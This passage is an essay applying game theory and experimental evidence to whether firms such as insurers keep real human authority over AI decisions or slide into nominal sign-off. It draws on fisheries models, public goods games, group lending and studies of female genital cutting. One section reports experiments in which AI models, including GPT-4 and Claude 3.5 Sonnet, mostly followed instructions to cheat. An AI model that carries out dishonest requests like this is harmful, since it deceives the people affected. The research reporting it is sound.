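The collapse comes from the link between the villagers' choices and the fish stock. When the stock shrinks, cooperators fish less so that it can recover, but defectors don't. The gap between their incomes widens, more cooperators defect, and the stock shrinks further. Neither the villagers nor the fish would cause a collapse on their own, because the temptation to defect weakens as defection spreads and there is less to gain from other people's restraint, and the fish breed faster, in percentage terms,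 when there are fewer of them.

Better equipment, a larger population or more working time can each set off this spiral. Solving the model with the values that Richter and colleagues use for their main example gives the following path as working time increases:

| Working time per member | Share who cooperate |
|---|---|
| 0.61 | 99% |
| 0.65 | 85% |
| 0.70 | 63% |
| 0.72 | 47% |
| 0.73 | about 1% |

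To restore cooperation, working time would have to fall below about 0.69, even though two thirds of the village still cooperated at that level while working time was rising. The fish stock shows little sign of the coming collapse. Between the first and fourth rows of the table, it declines only from 24% to 21% of its natural maximum, because the remaining cooperators cut back to make up for the defectors. It then drops to 14%.

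In *Regime shifts in a social-ecological system*, Lade, Tavoni and colleagues (2013) study a similar community that ostracizes defectors. Cooperators might refuse to lend a defector machinery or to carry the defector's goods to market. Cooperation grows when the harm from ostracism, plus the cost of the extra work that defectors do, exceeds the extra income from defecting. This is the insurers' rule with ostracism in place of the penalty *p*·*x*.

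As the number of cooperators in this model falls, ostracism weakens faster than the number does. Under a formula that Lade and colleagues give as a close match to their ostracism curve, a community with 80% cooperators can hurt a defector about 13 times as much as one with 40%. The norm can therefore look strong until a moderate number of people stop cooperating, and then lose nearly all its force. When Lade and colleagues made ostracism proportional to the number of cooperators, the collapse was smaller but still sudden.

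In their main example, the collapse begins when the resource becomes more abundant, for instance because more water flows into the system. Defectors profit from the increase more than cooperators do, so some cooperators defect, ostracism weakens, and the community ends up overusing a resource that had been growing. Better AI would affect insurers in much the same way, because it would add most to the profits of those who delegate.

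Researchers disagree about whether scarcity or abundance threatens cooperation more. Nhim, Richter and Zhu (2019), in *The resilience of social norms of cooperation under resource scarcity and inequality*, review models and experiments on both sides. Scarcity leaves less to gain by breaking the norm, but it can also make restraint a greater sacrifice for those who practise it. In their own model, farmers share a river over a wet and a dry season, and cooperators punish those who take too much. They find that norms may collapse when water becomes scarce or variable, especially if several pressures coincide.

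In the narrow insurance market, the norm could collapse if two pressures coincided. The average gain starts at 1 and the penalty, *p*, at 2. The norm could survive a rise in the average gain to 1.3, or a fall in *p* to 1.7 because customers have become less angry about AI. Both changes together would end it, because the largest gain would be 1.8 and the largest possible penalty only 1.7.

### Fold bifurcations and warning signs

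The point of collapse in these models is called a fold bifurcation, another name for the saddle-node bifurcation in the naming game. A stable state is like the bottom of a valley, where a ball rolls back after a small push. An unstable state is like the top of a ridge beside the valley, where a small push sends the ball down one side or the other. As conditions change, the valley becomes shallower and the ridge moves closer, until both disappear and the ball rolls to another valley that may be far away.

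As a market nears collapse, it recovers more slowly from small shocks, which suggests a way to predict the collapse. Suppose a scandal at one software supplier slightly changes the number of keepers in the bell-curve market. With an average gain of 1, about 27% of the change remains after one round of decisions and 7% after two. With an average gain of 1.18, just before the collapse, 89% remains after one round and 80% after two. Small shocks therefore accumulate. The share of keepers fluctuates about twice as widely as it does with an average gain of 1, and each reading resembles the previous one more closely (higher autocorrelation).

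Lade and colleagues looked for both signs in a simulated collapse. They scored each trend on a scale where 1 means a steady rise and 0 means no trend. For the share of cooperators, the width of the fluctuations scored 0.86 and autocorrelation 0.46. They call these results preliminary because they come from one simulated history and may depend on how the data are smoothed. A third method, which combines data with knowledge of how the system works, scored 0.76 but needs far more information.

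Such signs would be hard to use for human authority. Someone would have to measure frequently the share of insurers whose doctors really decide, which nominal sign-off hides. The warning would also have to come early enough to act on, and Lade and colleagues note that no signal can do so if conditions change fast enough. Some collapses give no such warning. In the narrow market, everyone keeps the norm until the average gain reaches 1.5, and even just before that point insurers recover from a small enough shock in a single round.

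### Does human judgement run down like a fish stock?

Social penalties such as ostracism can produce a collapse without a shrinking resource. If the extra income from defecting stayed fixed in the model by Lade and colleagues, ostracism alone could still leave the community with two stable outcomes, one where everyone cooperates and one where nobody does. The spiral that Richter and colleagues describe requires a resource that people can deplete, because social pressure in their village is self-correcting. Only the kind of feedback that works without such a resource applies directly to human authority.

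Human skill might play the same role as the fish. If delegation shrinks the pool of experienced reviewers, as Catalini and colleagues expect, an insurer will gain more from delegating as its rivals delegate.

The loss of skilled reviewers could turn a gradual decline into a sudden collapse. Suppose the insurers' gains are spread evenly over a range 2.5 wide, again with *p* = 2. The range is larger than the penalty, so the norm can't collapse suddenly. Everyone keeps until the average gain reaches 0.75, and the share of keepers then falls steadily, reaching zero at 1.25. Now suppose that the loss of skilled reviewers would add 1 point to every insurer's gain if all of them delegated, and proportionately less if only some did. Each departure then reduces the penalty and also raises the gain from delegating. Together the two effects add up to 3, which exceeds 2.5, so the norm collapses completely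 once the average gain, excluding the gain from lost skill, passes 0.75. It doesn't return until that average falls below 0.25.

The extra point is only an illustration, and skill differs from fish. Fish recover if people leave them alone, whereas doctors have to practise, although they keep many of their skills by treating patients. Skill also fades slowly, so a collapse that depended on it would take years even if a tiny change had set it off. A regulator might have time to notice, but experienced reviewers would be retiring in the meantime.

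### Slides in the laboratory

In experiments, cooperation usually declines gradually. In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much money to put into a fund that benefits them all. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, had 140 students in Zurich play ten rounds in groups of four, with new groups each round. Each player had 20 tokens per round. The game was a many-player prisoner's dilemma because each token put into the fund paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole gained 0.6.

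Contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell by roughly 0.6 tokens per round. They declined in all six sessions. Payoffs never changed, and there was no committed minority of confederates.

To find out why, Fischbacher and Gächter also asked the players how much they would contribute at each possible average contribution by the others. The answers affected what the players earned, so they had a reason to answer honestly. Conditional cooperators made up 55% of the players, and 23% would contribute nothing whatever the others did. Another 12% would contribute more as others did, but only up to a point. On average, the answers followed the line

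contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × the others' average contribution.

If everyone followed this line and expected the others to repeat their last contributions, an average of 8 tokens would fall to 4.4, then 2.8, 2.1 and 1.9, and settle near 1.7. Each drop is smaller than the last because people cut their own contributions by less than half a token for each token others cut. The wide insurance market behaves the same way, since each departure directly causes an average of 0.4 more. A sudden collapse would require people to respond by more than the change they were responding to, over at least part of the range.

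Fischbacher and Gächter call such people imperfect conditional cooperators. They give more when others give more, but usually not as much as the others do. Perfect conditional cooperators, who match the others exactly, would have stayed at 8 tokens. The real decline was slower than the sequence above because players changed their expectations only partly after each round. Free riders sped up the decline but weren't necessary for it. One simulation gave each player their own answers, and another had every player follow the average line. Contributions fell at much the same rate in both, except near the end.

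A rival explanation is that players contribute at first because they are confused and stop as they learn what pays. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* reports an experiment with 616 Swiss university participants that separated information about others' contributions from information about one's own earnings. Contributions fell more when players saw their earnings, as the learning explanation predicts. Fischbacher and Gächter required players to answer ten questions about the rules correctly before starting, but people can pass such a test and still learn from experience. If learning explains most of the decline, we can learn little from these experiments about insurers, whose accountants already know what delegating would save.

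Neither explanation rules out a sudden collapse of human authority. The players in the Zurich experiment couldn't punish anybody, so only conscience and expectations sustained their contributions. A strong enough social penalty could make the decline sudden instead of gradual.

### What punishment adds

Punishment raises contributions in public goods games. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 7,100 people in 360 versions of the game, varying 14 features such as group size and the number of rounds. Each version with punishment had an otherwise identical version without it. In the first and larger set of versions, players gave an average of 73% of what they could when there was no punishment and 80% when there was.

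The extra cooperation often wasn't worth the cost. Both the punisher and the person punished lose money, and in the same set of games Alsobay and colleagues found that punishment reduced the average group earnings score from 0.71 to 0.63, where 1 means full cooperation without punishment. The effect ranged from a 43% improvement in some kinds of game to a 44% loss in others, and the best predictor of the effect was whether players could talk to each other. Insurers who can discuss what counts as a breach may therefore need fewer punishments than insurers who have to guess, although competition law may limit what they can discuss.

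The experiment compared games with and without punishment, so it shows that penalties can support a costly norm. Because the temptation to free-ride didn't rise during play, it doesn't test whether such a norm collapses suddenly when the temptation grows.

People can also break a rule to different degrees. A doctor might skim a file instead of reading it, and a colleague who notices might stop opening files altogether. *Contagion and escalation of rule violations* combines simulations with an experiment on 750 people. After seeing a minor violation, many participants committed one too, and a minority committed a worse one. In the simulations, even rare escalation could rapidly turn widespread compliance into collective rule breaking. If reviewers behave similarly, those at a company could go from exercising real authority to merely signing off, without anyone deciding that they should.

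### Five years of group loans

Laboratory games last an hour or two, so they may miss slower changes. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed 7,108 borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. They borrowed in groups of about five. If a group didn't repay in full, all its members lost access to future credit, so each had an incentive to pay less and let the others make up the difference. This isn't exactly a prisoner's dilemma, because a member whose payment decides whether the group repays in full may gain by paying.

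Repayment started high and declined gradually over each loan. It recovered sharply when a group began a new loan and staff reminded its members of their responsibilities. On average, groups that continued to another loan paid 0.64 percentage points less of the amount due with each round, and 4.24 points more when the new loan began. But repayment declined faster with each new loan.

A gradual decline in the average can hide sudden failures in particular groups. Sabin and colleagues interviewed members of 35 groups. In most, some members missed loan payments and later resumed them. In three groups, one defection led to others, and in one of the 35 every member eventually stopped paying. The share of groups paying nothing also grew during each loan and from one loan to the next. Human authority over AI might likewise decline steadily across an industry while individual companies lose it abruptly.

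The borrowers described becoming "relaxed" and "tired of paying", and Sabin and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to lost motivation. They argue that learning was not the cause, because people who had learned that defecting pays would have no reason to resume cooperating after a reminder. Doctors who review AI recommendations all day may tire similarly, and regular retraining might restore their attention for a while. Retraining would have less effect on an insurer that had delegated decisions to AI to save money.

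### Why recovery is harder than decline

The borrowers could recover quickly because their groups and the lender's sanctions were still in place. After a collapse like the one in the narrow insurance market, the sanctions are gone too. Making people angrier at delegators then raises *p* but not the penalty, which is *p*·*x*, because *x* is zero.

A committed minority could rebuild the norm, but it would need to be larger the more AI had improved. In the narrow market, the minorities needed to end and to restore the norm are as follows, if the remaining insurers' gains are still spread evenly over the same range:

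| Average gain | Committed delegators needed to end the norm | Committed keepers needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | just over 45% | just over 5% |
| 1 | just over 25% | just over 25% |
| 1.4 | just over 5% | just over 45% |

The 25% in the middle row matches the naming game result only by coincidence. At an average gain of 1.5, the norm is about to fail even with no committed delegators, and restoring it would take half the market. Falling gains could also restore it, but AI systems are unlikely to become less capable or more expensive.

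Lade and colleagues think that a community that has lost its norm might never recover it without some new mechanism. For insurers, that could be a fine that doesn't depend on what others do. If every insurer delegates and the average gain from delegating is 1, a fine of just over 0.5 would make the insurers with the least to gain stop. This would begin to rebuild the social penalty, and the other insurers would then stop too. The government could then abolish the fine, because the restored penalty of 2 would exceed every insurer's gain.

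If the average gain had already reached 1.6, the government would need a fine of just over 1.1 to start the recovery. It could later reduce the fine to 0.1 but could never abolish it, because the largest gain would be 2.1 and the social penalty only 2. If the government had imposed a fine of 0.1 before the collapse, every insurer would have continued to keep the norm.

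## How could one tell from behaviour which game is being played?

As long as every insurer keeps human authority over its AI, one that would lose business by delegating alone behaves just like one that fears a penalty. To tell them apart, we need a situation in which they would act differently. Social scientists have looked for such situations in a long dispute over whether families continue female genital cutting because other families do. The practice removes or injures part of a girl's external genitals for no medical reason. It has no known health benefit and can cause infection, infertility and death. More than 200 million women alive today have undergone it (Novak 2020, *Persistent norms and tipping points*).

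### Footbinding and the marriage market

In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, Mackie (1996) argued that female genital cutting is a coordination convention, because where men will marry only cut women, a family that stops alone ruins its daughter's marriage prospects. He compared this with footbinding in China, where reformers formed associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share with bound feet was 99% in 1889, 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. Mackie predicted that similar pledges would help end cutting, and that if it ended, it would end quickly.

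*Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, by Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, expresses the theory as a small model. Suppose a marriage is worth 4 to each family, cutting a daughter costs her family 1, and marriages succeed only between families with the same practice. Two families that cut get 3 each, and two that don't get 4 each. In a mismatched pair, the family that cuts gets −1 and the other gets 0. Cutting is the better choice if more than five eighths of other families cut. This is almost the insurers' coordination game, except that everyone is now stuck in the worse equilibrium.

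Mackie's own diagram is closer to a stag hunt. In it, binding a daughter's feet becomes more valuable as other families stop, because it gives her more of an advantage over other brides. But the value of natural feet rises faster and overtakes the value of binding at the tipping point. If natural feet had never caught up, binding would have been a dominant strategy and the families would have been in a prisoner's dilemma. Mackie compares the families to an audience that stays standing although everyone would rather sit. But someone who stands up in a seated audience usually sees better, at least until the people behind complain, so the comparison fits a prisoner's dilemma with penalties just as well.

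Some of Mackie's evidence is ambiguous in the same way. In a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students, about 60% of both sexes wanted to abolish female genital cutting, but 66% of the women and 50% of the men planned to have their own daughters cut. Mackie calls this a sure sign of an inferior convention. But people in a prisoner's dilemma would give the same answers. The hockey players showed a similar pattern when they voted for a helmet rule and played without helmets.

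A village on the Nile provides better evidence. Families there switched to a less severe form of cutting around 1969. Some older girls who had already undergone the severe form stayed unmarried, while their younger sisters and cousins found husbands. If the severe form made it harder for a girl to marry once other families had dropped it, families did gain by making the same choice as others.

The sudden end of footbinding has a rival explanation. Hill Gates, whose unpublished survey Mackie discusses in a footnote, found that almost none of her respondents remembered receiving any propaganda against it. She argued that factory goods had displaced the textiles that women with bound feet made at home. Mackie thought her findings complemented his own. But if she was right, this economic change could have ended the practice quickly even if no family cared what the others did.

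### Henna and school medicals in Sudan

If families coordinate, nearly all families in a marriage market should cut their daughters, or nearly none should. Efferson and colleagues tested this prediction in 2013 in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. They doubted that parents would answer survey questions honestly, so they used henna as a sign of cutting. Families almost always put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut, and at no other time in her early childhood. Traces stay on her toenails for several weeks. Girls in Gezira are usually cut by the summer before they start school at six.

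Photographers took pictures of the feet of about 2,300 girls entering primary school. Doctors at the usual medical examinations also asked each girl about "purification", the local word for cutting. The researchers combined the photographs and the answers to estimate the rate of cutting in each community.

One community had a rate of 100%, and the other 44 fell between 0% and 100%. Ranked from lowest to highest, the rates rose without a visible jump. A statistical model that gave each community its own rate also fitted far better than one that allowed only two rates, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. The missing jump is the more persuasive result, because the two-rate model is a strict version of Mackie's theory and communities with the same norm could still differ a little.

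A community might contain two marriage markets, one for families that cut and one for families that don't. Its overall rate would then be intermediate even though each market had a clear norm. Efferson and colleagues looked into this in three ways:

- They asked 2,458 adults whether their family would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice. In every community, some said yes and some said no.
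- They extended their model so that families could choose whether to insist on a match and could sort themselves into separate marriage markets. It still had no stable mixture of the two practices within a community.
- They gave 2,260 adults a test of how readily they linked drawings of cut and uncut girls with positive or negative words. Two coexisting norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but there was only one.

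The researchers concluded that families who cut and families who don't often live next door to each other. They left open that marriage prospects sometimes matter, since some families in every community said so. *Female genital cutting is largely a family matter*, Müller's summary for the University of Zurich, reports the researchers' concern that public declarations may simply gather families already inclined to stop.

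Bellemare, Novak and Steinmetz (2015), in *All in the family*, studied surveys that asked 310,613 women in 13 West African countries whether female genital cutting should continue. Novak's *Why Do Harmful Norms Persist?* reports that they traced 87% of the variation in answers to individuals and households, and only 13% to villages and larger areas. If support were 68% in half of all villages and 32% in the other half, about 87% of the variation would lie within villages. If support in every village were either zero or 100%, none would. But these answers don't show whether the women had cut a daughter, and people stuck in a bad convention may all conform to it while disagreeing about it privately.

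### Who counts as a neighbour?

Rates also depend on how researchers draw the boundaries of a group. For *Social norm coordination and readiness to change female genital cutting*, Wander and Shell-Duncan (2020) surveyed 1,220 mothers in Senegal and The Gambia, where neighbours often belong to ethnic groups with different traditions. Suppose a village has two ethnic groups of equal size, and every family in one group cuts while no family in the other does. The village's rate is 50%, even though every family follows its own group's norm.

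Wander and Shell-Duncan therefore counted women as one community only if they shared both a village and an ethnic group. Rates of cutting then clustered near zero and 100%, as Mackie's theory predicts, although about a third of the communities were in between. Women's ratings of the social advantages of cutting also formed two clusters, with cut and uncut women mostly at opposite ends. Wander and Shell-Duncan say Efferson and colleagues dismissed the theory prematurely. They doubt that a test of rapid associations can capture how parents weigh advantages and disadvantages.

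Their clusters could also arise because each ethnic group teaches its members a different belief about cutting, so that families make the same choice without caring what their neighbours do. *Analysing Normative Influences on the Prevalence of Female Genital Mutilation/Cutting*, a study of Senegalese surveys, has the same problem. It uses the share of cut women in a girl's community as one of its measures of social norms, but that share could reflect convictions that neighbours grew up with rather than their influence on each other.

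One of Wander and Shell-Duncan's own findings also fits poorly with the idea of a trap. They classified 820 women by what they wanted and what they expected. Fewer than 1% opposed cutting but expected the girls in their family to undergo it, while 10% supported it or were unsure but expected that the girls would not.

The communities with intermediate rates may have been partway through a change. Senegal banned cutting in 1999, and campaigners had organised public declarations in some of the villages. A single survey can't distinguish a community halfway through a switch from one that has settled at 50%, but repeated surveys could. *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia* treats persistent intermediate rates as evidence against the coordination theory.

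### Influence without a jump, and belief without influence

Even a lasting, smooth spread of rates doesn't show that families ignore each other, because their thresholds may differ. Suppose half the families in each village follow their neighbours and the other half have made up their minds, like the firms in the insurance market. If the share of families that always cut varied between villages from 10% to 40%, the villages would settle at rates from 20% to 80%. If the villages were spread evenly over that range, researchers would see no jump, even though half of the families that cut would be following their neighbours.

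Novak looked for differing thresholds in data on more than 27,000 women in Burkina Faso. A family that cuts its daughter when the local rate is 80% has a threshold of at most 80%, and one that refrains when the rate is 60% has a threshold of at least 60%. Novak used many such limits to estimate how thresholds were distributed in each community. Some communities had a tipping point, while others had a stable intermediate rate.

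Researchers can't tell from these limits how much any one family responds to its neighbours. At a local rate of 80%, a family that would cut regardless of what others did (a threshold of zero) makes the same choice as one that would stop if the rate fell to 78%. To distinguish them, researchers would need to know what each would do at other rates.

A strong tendency to conform also does not guarantee that change will spread. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr found in *The promise and the peril of using social influence* that even when conformity is pervasive, the further changes an intervention sets off can range from irrelevant to indispensable.

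The evidence against a simple coordination game doesn't show that families are in a prisoner's dilemma. Efferson and colleagues suggest that some parents may cut their daughters because they think their religion requires it or that it makes the girls feminine. Unlike people in a prisoner's dilemma, those parents wouldn't welcome a rule that stopped everyone. Another suggestion, that powerful men demand costly proof of fidelity from brides, is closer to a dilemma, because a family may gain an advantage by cutting and lose it when the others do the same.

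Private belief could also explain why people keep human authority over AI. A hospital director may think that patients deserve a human decision, or that the software makes too many mistakes. That director will keep human authority whatever other hospitals do, and is not tempted to delegate, so no norm is needed to prevent it. Yanagizawa-Drott's (2026) survey of research on changing norms likewise separates people's intrinsic values from their material payoffs and from their interactions with others.

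### Telling people what others think

Experiments can separate these motives better than surveys of existing behaviour, because researchers can change one thing at a time. In *Changing Harmful Norms through Information and Coordination*, Gulesci, Ferreira and colleagues tried to reduce infibulation in Somalia, where 98% of women have undergone genital cutting. Infibulation is the most severe form, in which the wound is sewn up to leave only a small opening. The researchers corrected people's beliefs about how many others supported it, organised public declarations against it, or did both.

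People had overestimated support for infibulation, and correcting the mistake reduced the practice by 39% over two years. Public declarations had no effect except in communities where participants already expected wide support for stopping. Doing both worked no better than correcting beliefs alone. The results suggest that many families respond to what they believe about others, which they would not do if they were acting on a fixed private belief or facing a dilemma without penalties. But if coordination had been the main obstacle, the declarations should have achieved more.

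Some families moved to a milder form of female genital cutting instead of stopping. *A Stepping Stone Approach to Norm Transitions* (Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues, 2025) finds that the milder form may become the new norm. Nominal human sign-off might likewise become a lasting compromise between human authority and open delegation.

*Does it matter what others think?* (Gichohi, Kotsadam and colleagues, 2025) reports a less intensive experiment in Ethiopia. The researchers first interviewed 3,145 parents, who also tended to overestimate local support for cutting. Almost half of those who opposed the practice already had a cut daughter. About two and a half years later, the researchers told randomly selected parents how many people in a nearby community opposed cutting.

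The share of fathers who planned to have a daughter cut fell by 8 percentage points, but mothers' plans didn't change. The effect on fathers is uncertain because it only partly holds up after statistical corrections for testing several outcomes. It is also unclear why fathers' plans changed, since their stated beliefs about support in their own community didn't. Some may have taken other people's opposition as evidence that cutting is harmful, which would be learning rather than conformity.

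### Four tests for human authority over AI

Similar methods could show why firms keep decisions with people. The table gives the simplest prediction for each explanation. In an "unrestrained dilemma", a firm gains from delegating to AI no matter what other firms do, and neither penalties nor conscience stops it from doing so.

| Test | Coordination convention | Unrestrained dilemma | Costly norm backed by penalties | Private belief in human judgement |
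|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the share of firms that keep in separate markets | Near 0% or 100%, with a gap between | Near 0% in every market | A gap if firms' gains are similar, a smooth spread if they differ widely | Follows local beliefs, with or without a gap |
| Ask firms what they would do at different levels of compliance by others | Keep above a threshold | Delegate at every level | Keep above a threshold, but delegate at every level if nobody would find out | Keep at every level |
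| Make delegating cheaper while others' behaviour stays the same | No change unless the saving exceeds the loss from being out of step | Any firm still keeping delegates once it pays | Firms delegate once the gain exceeds the penalty | No change |
| Tell firms that more rivals delegate than they thought, while costs stay the same | More firms delegate | No change | More firms delegate | No change, unless the news alters the belief |

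The comparison between markets is the easiest to misread. A law can put every firm in a market at 100% sign-off on paper, so researchers should compare markets with the same rules. They also need an equivalent of the henna, a sign of real authority that doesn't depend on what the company reports. For example, an auditor could slip 50 files with an obvious software error into the doctors' queue. If the doctors corrected only three, their sign-off would be nominal, whatever the company's policy.

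To test whether compliance depends on what others do, researchers could ask claims directors whether they would keep human authority over AI if 10% of their rivals did, then 30%, and so on. Gächter and colleagues asked similar questions about the traffic light. Under either a convention or an enforced norm, directors may keep authority only once enough rivals do, so researchers should then repeat the questions, asking directors to assume that no customer, regulator or rival could find out. An insurer whose systems have to match those of its hospitals would still keep human authority if its rivals did, while one that feared only a penalty would delegate to the AI.

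A director with a conscience might keep humans in charge of AI even if no one would find out otherwise, so researchers would also have to ask how much delegating would save. Directors may also give whatever answer sounds responsible. To discourage this, firms could agree in advance to a trial period after saying what they would do at different levels of compliance by their rivals. Each firm would then have to do what it had said for the level its rivals actually reached.

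Researchers could test the effect of cost by offering a discount on AI review to a few randomly chosen firms. The group would have to be small enough that the rest of the market barely changed. Otherwise the researchers would face the same problem as historians of footbinding, who have to separate the effect of cheap factory goods from the effect of other families' choices.

The size of the discount needed to make an insurer delegate helps show which game is being played. In the original coordination table, an insurer whose rival keeps gets 4 by keeping and 0 by delegating, so it would delegate only for a discount of more than 4. In the dilemma with a penalty of 2, it gets 3 by keeping and 2 by delegating, so any discount above 1 would be enough. The threshold is also 1 in the stag hunt, where the payoffs are 4 and 3. A regulator could distinguish the dilemma from the stag hunt by letting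 some firms delegate confidentially. Without the penalty, a firm in the dilemma would delegate, while a firm in the stag hunt would still keep.

Researchers should test the effects of price and accuracy separately. A director who distrusts the software may ignore a discount but delegate after seeing proof that it makes fewer mistakes than doctors, while one who thinks that people have a right to a human decision may refuse to delegate in either case.

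News about rivals can also change a firm's opinion of the software. If a respected insurer delegates, others may infer that AI review works well. Researchers could reduce this effect by giving every firm the same accuracy figures before telling a random half how many of their rivals delegate.

The size of the response to such news matters as much as its direction. Suppose that, after the news, firms' estimate of the share of rivals that keep human authority falls by 10 percentage points. The decline can feed on itself only if the share of these firms that keep it then falls by more than 10 points. Calculating the ratio of the two changes requires measuring both beliefs and choices. The experiment in Ethiopia can't provide this ratio because fathers' plans changed but their measured beliefs didn't.

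Measuring the ratio once wouldn't be enough either, because it can rise as AI improves. In the bell-curve market, the ratio more than triples as the average gain from delegating rises from 1 to just below the level at which the norm collapses. A researcher who ran the experiment only at a gain of 1 would find firms responding weakly to each other and might wrongly conclude that the norm could not collapse.

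## Do people and firms gain from delegating to AI regardless of what others do?

An insurer is in a prisoner's dilemma only if it gains by delegating to AI whether its rivals all keep decisions with humans or all delegate, and its delegating harms the others enough that all would be better off if none delegated. If an insurer doesn't gain by delegating alone, either there is no temptation to resist or the norm is a convention. If delegating helps others, nobody needs a norm against it.

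The tests in the previous section would require an industry's cooperation, but experiments and records of AI use already show part of the payoffs. They cover bargaining, freelance work and programming more often than insurance, and many measure people's use of AI rather than whether they hand decisions over to it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) caution in *The social consequences of AI delegation* that evidence of people delegating their decisions is still uneven.

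### Games in which delegating helped the group

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player knew what the chips were worth to them, but not to the others. Everyone played three bargaining games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. An "Advisor" suggested moves that the player could change, a "Coach" commented on moves the player had drafted, and a "Delegate" moved for the player, who had no veto. Players decided each turn whether to use the help, and the others couldn't see what they chose.

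In an earlier study, groups without AI had achieved about 54% of the possible gains from trade. Groups with access to the Delegate achieved about 8 percentage points more, while the Advisor and the Coach made little difference. Players often changed or ignored the AI's suggestions, and tended to make the trades smaller. The Delegate's benefit is uncertain because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing three kinds of help.

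Players who had access to the Delegate but never used it to make an offer also did well, gaining 21.6% more than players in the earlier study and slightly more than those who did use it. This result doesn't hold after the correction either, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the players who chose to play for themselves may have been good bargainers. Taken at face value, though, the result reverses the dilemma, because delegating benefits others and those who don't delegate share that benefit without giving up control.

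Even so, when asked which kind of help they would choose for another game, only 19% of players picked the Delegate, while 44% picked the Advisor, 15% the Coach and 21% no help. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the barrier to delegating was psychological, since people disliked giving up control even when delegating seemed to earn them more. Players didn't learn from the instructions how well the AI played, so some may simply have doubted it. In either case, someone who values control more than the extra earnings is personally worse off delegating and will keep control without any norm.

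An older experiment found the same reluctance. Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021), in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, put people in groups of six and gave each person 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, a member could pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the group paid in at least 120 units in total, the members kept whatever they had left. If not, they had a 90% chance of losing it all.

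In a collective risk game, eight of 12 groups reached the target when people played for themselves. When every member had to choose a simple program to play instead, 13 of 15 groups reached it, as did seven of eight groups whose members customised their programs. With so few groups, a gap at least this large in favour of the delegating groups combined would appear about one time in six even if delegating had no effect. Most people who had delegated still said they would rather play for themselves next time. The published version, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), adds that earnings varied more between players when programs took part.

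These groups correspond to two cells of a payoff table, one where everyone keeps control of their decisions and one where everyone delegates. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone must be better off in the first than in the second, but here the group seems to have done at least as well in the second. The experiment had no lone delegators, so it can't show whether someone gains by delegating when no one else does. Delegating may also have helped because players couldn't change their programs during the game, which committed them to a plan, whereas an insurer can change its software at any time.

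The choice between keeping a decision and delegating it doesn't look like a prisoner's dilemma in either experiment, but the evidence is weak, and players in both games had a lot to gain from cooperating. Delegation appeals to people for a different reason when they can gain by cheating.

### Delegating to avoid a guilty conscience

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten die rolls that only they could see. Each report paid one cent per spot, so an honest person would earn 35 cents on average and someone who always reported a six would earn 60. Among people who made their own reports, 95% were honest.

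Other people had a machine report their rolls. About 75% of them were honest when they had to specify what the machine should report for each roll, and about 50% when they chose example data to train it on. About 15% were honest when they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The versions differed in how explicitly people had to ask the machine to cheat, but the most they could gain by cheating was the same in all of them.

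In the model of moral motives described earlier, this amounts to weakening the moral term, so conscience no longer outweighs the gain. An insurance executive who would never tell a doctor to refuse valid claims might give software a savings target. But when people were free to choose, only about half delegated, and the easier ways of cheating attracted no more people than the explicit one.

Köbis and colleagues also compared how people and AI models responded to written instructions. When told to cheat fully, about half of the people refused, even though obeying would have earned them more. The AI models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overwhelmingly complied. Explicit prohibitions reduced their compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Newer models may behave differently.

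A firm may therefore gain by delegating to AI what its employees would refuse to do, whatever its rivals do. The evidence for this private gain is fairly strong for individuals, since two experiments with about 1,400 people in total gave very similar results, but none of the participants was running a company. The gain also would not put insurers in a dilemma with each other if the harm fell only on patients. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest.

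### What visible delegation costs

People who delegate openly may lose the cooperation of others. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, tested this with an early version of ChatGPT, in an experiment with 3,552 participants. Most of them played five standard games in pairs, and in some versions one player could let ChatGPT choose. In a stag hunt, 24% did so when their partner would know, and 29% when the partner wouldn't. When they had to decide whether to trust a partner, 51% and 55% did. (The stag hunt here is the game that people handed over, so these figures don't show that the choice between keeping and delegating is itself a stag hunt.)

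In a prisoner's dilemma, 57% of players cooperated with a human partner, but only 49% did when ChatGPT chose for the partner. In the stag hunt, cooperation fell from 77% to 70%. ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so players' suspicion was misplaced there. When players couldn't tell whether a person or ChatGPT was choosing, they behaved as they did with a human, so delegating secretly did not reduce their cooperation.

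Some people will pay to punish AI users. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026), 491 people in Britain judged workers who had earned a bonus by counting small pictures in a grid. Each judge had 40 tokens, and giving one up destroyed five of the 100 tokens in a worker's bonus. On average, the judges destroyed 36% of the bonus of workers who had used AI for every task. They also destroyed more the more a worker had used AI, which is better evidence of punishment than the average, because some people in such games destroy money for no apparent reason.

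Workers who only reported that they hadn't used AI lost more than workers whose records proved it. An insurer that keeps its doctors instead of delegating to AI may therefore get little credit for saying so unless somebody can check. Both the reward for keeping people and the penalty for delegating depend on what others can observe.

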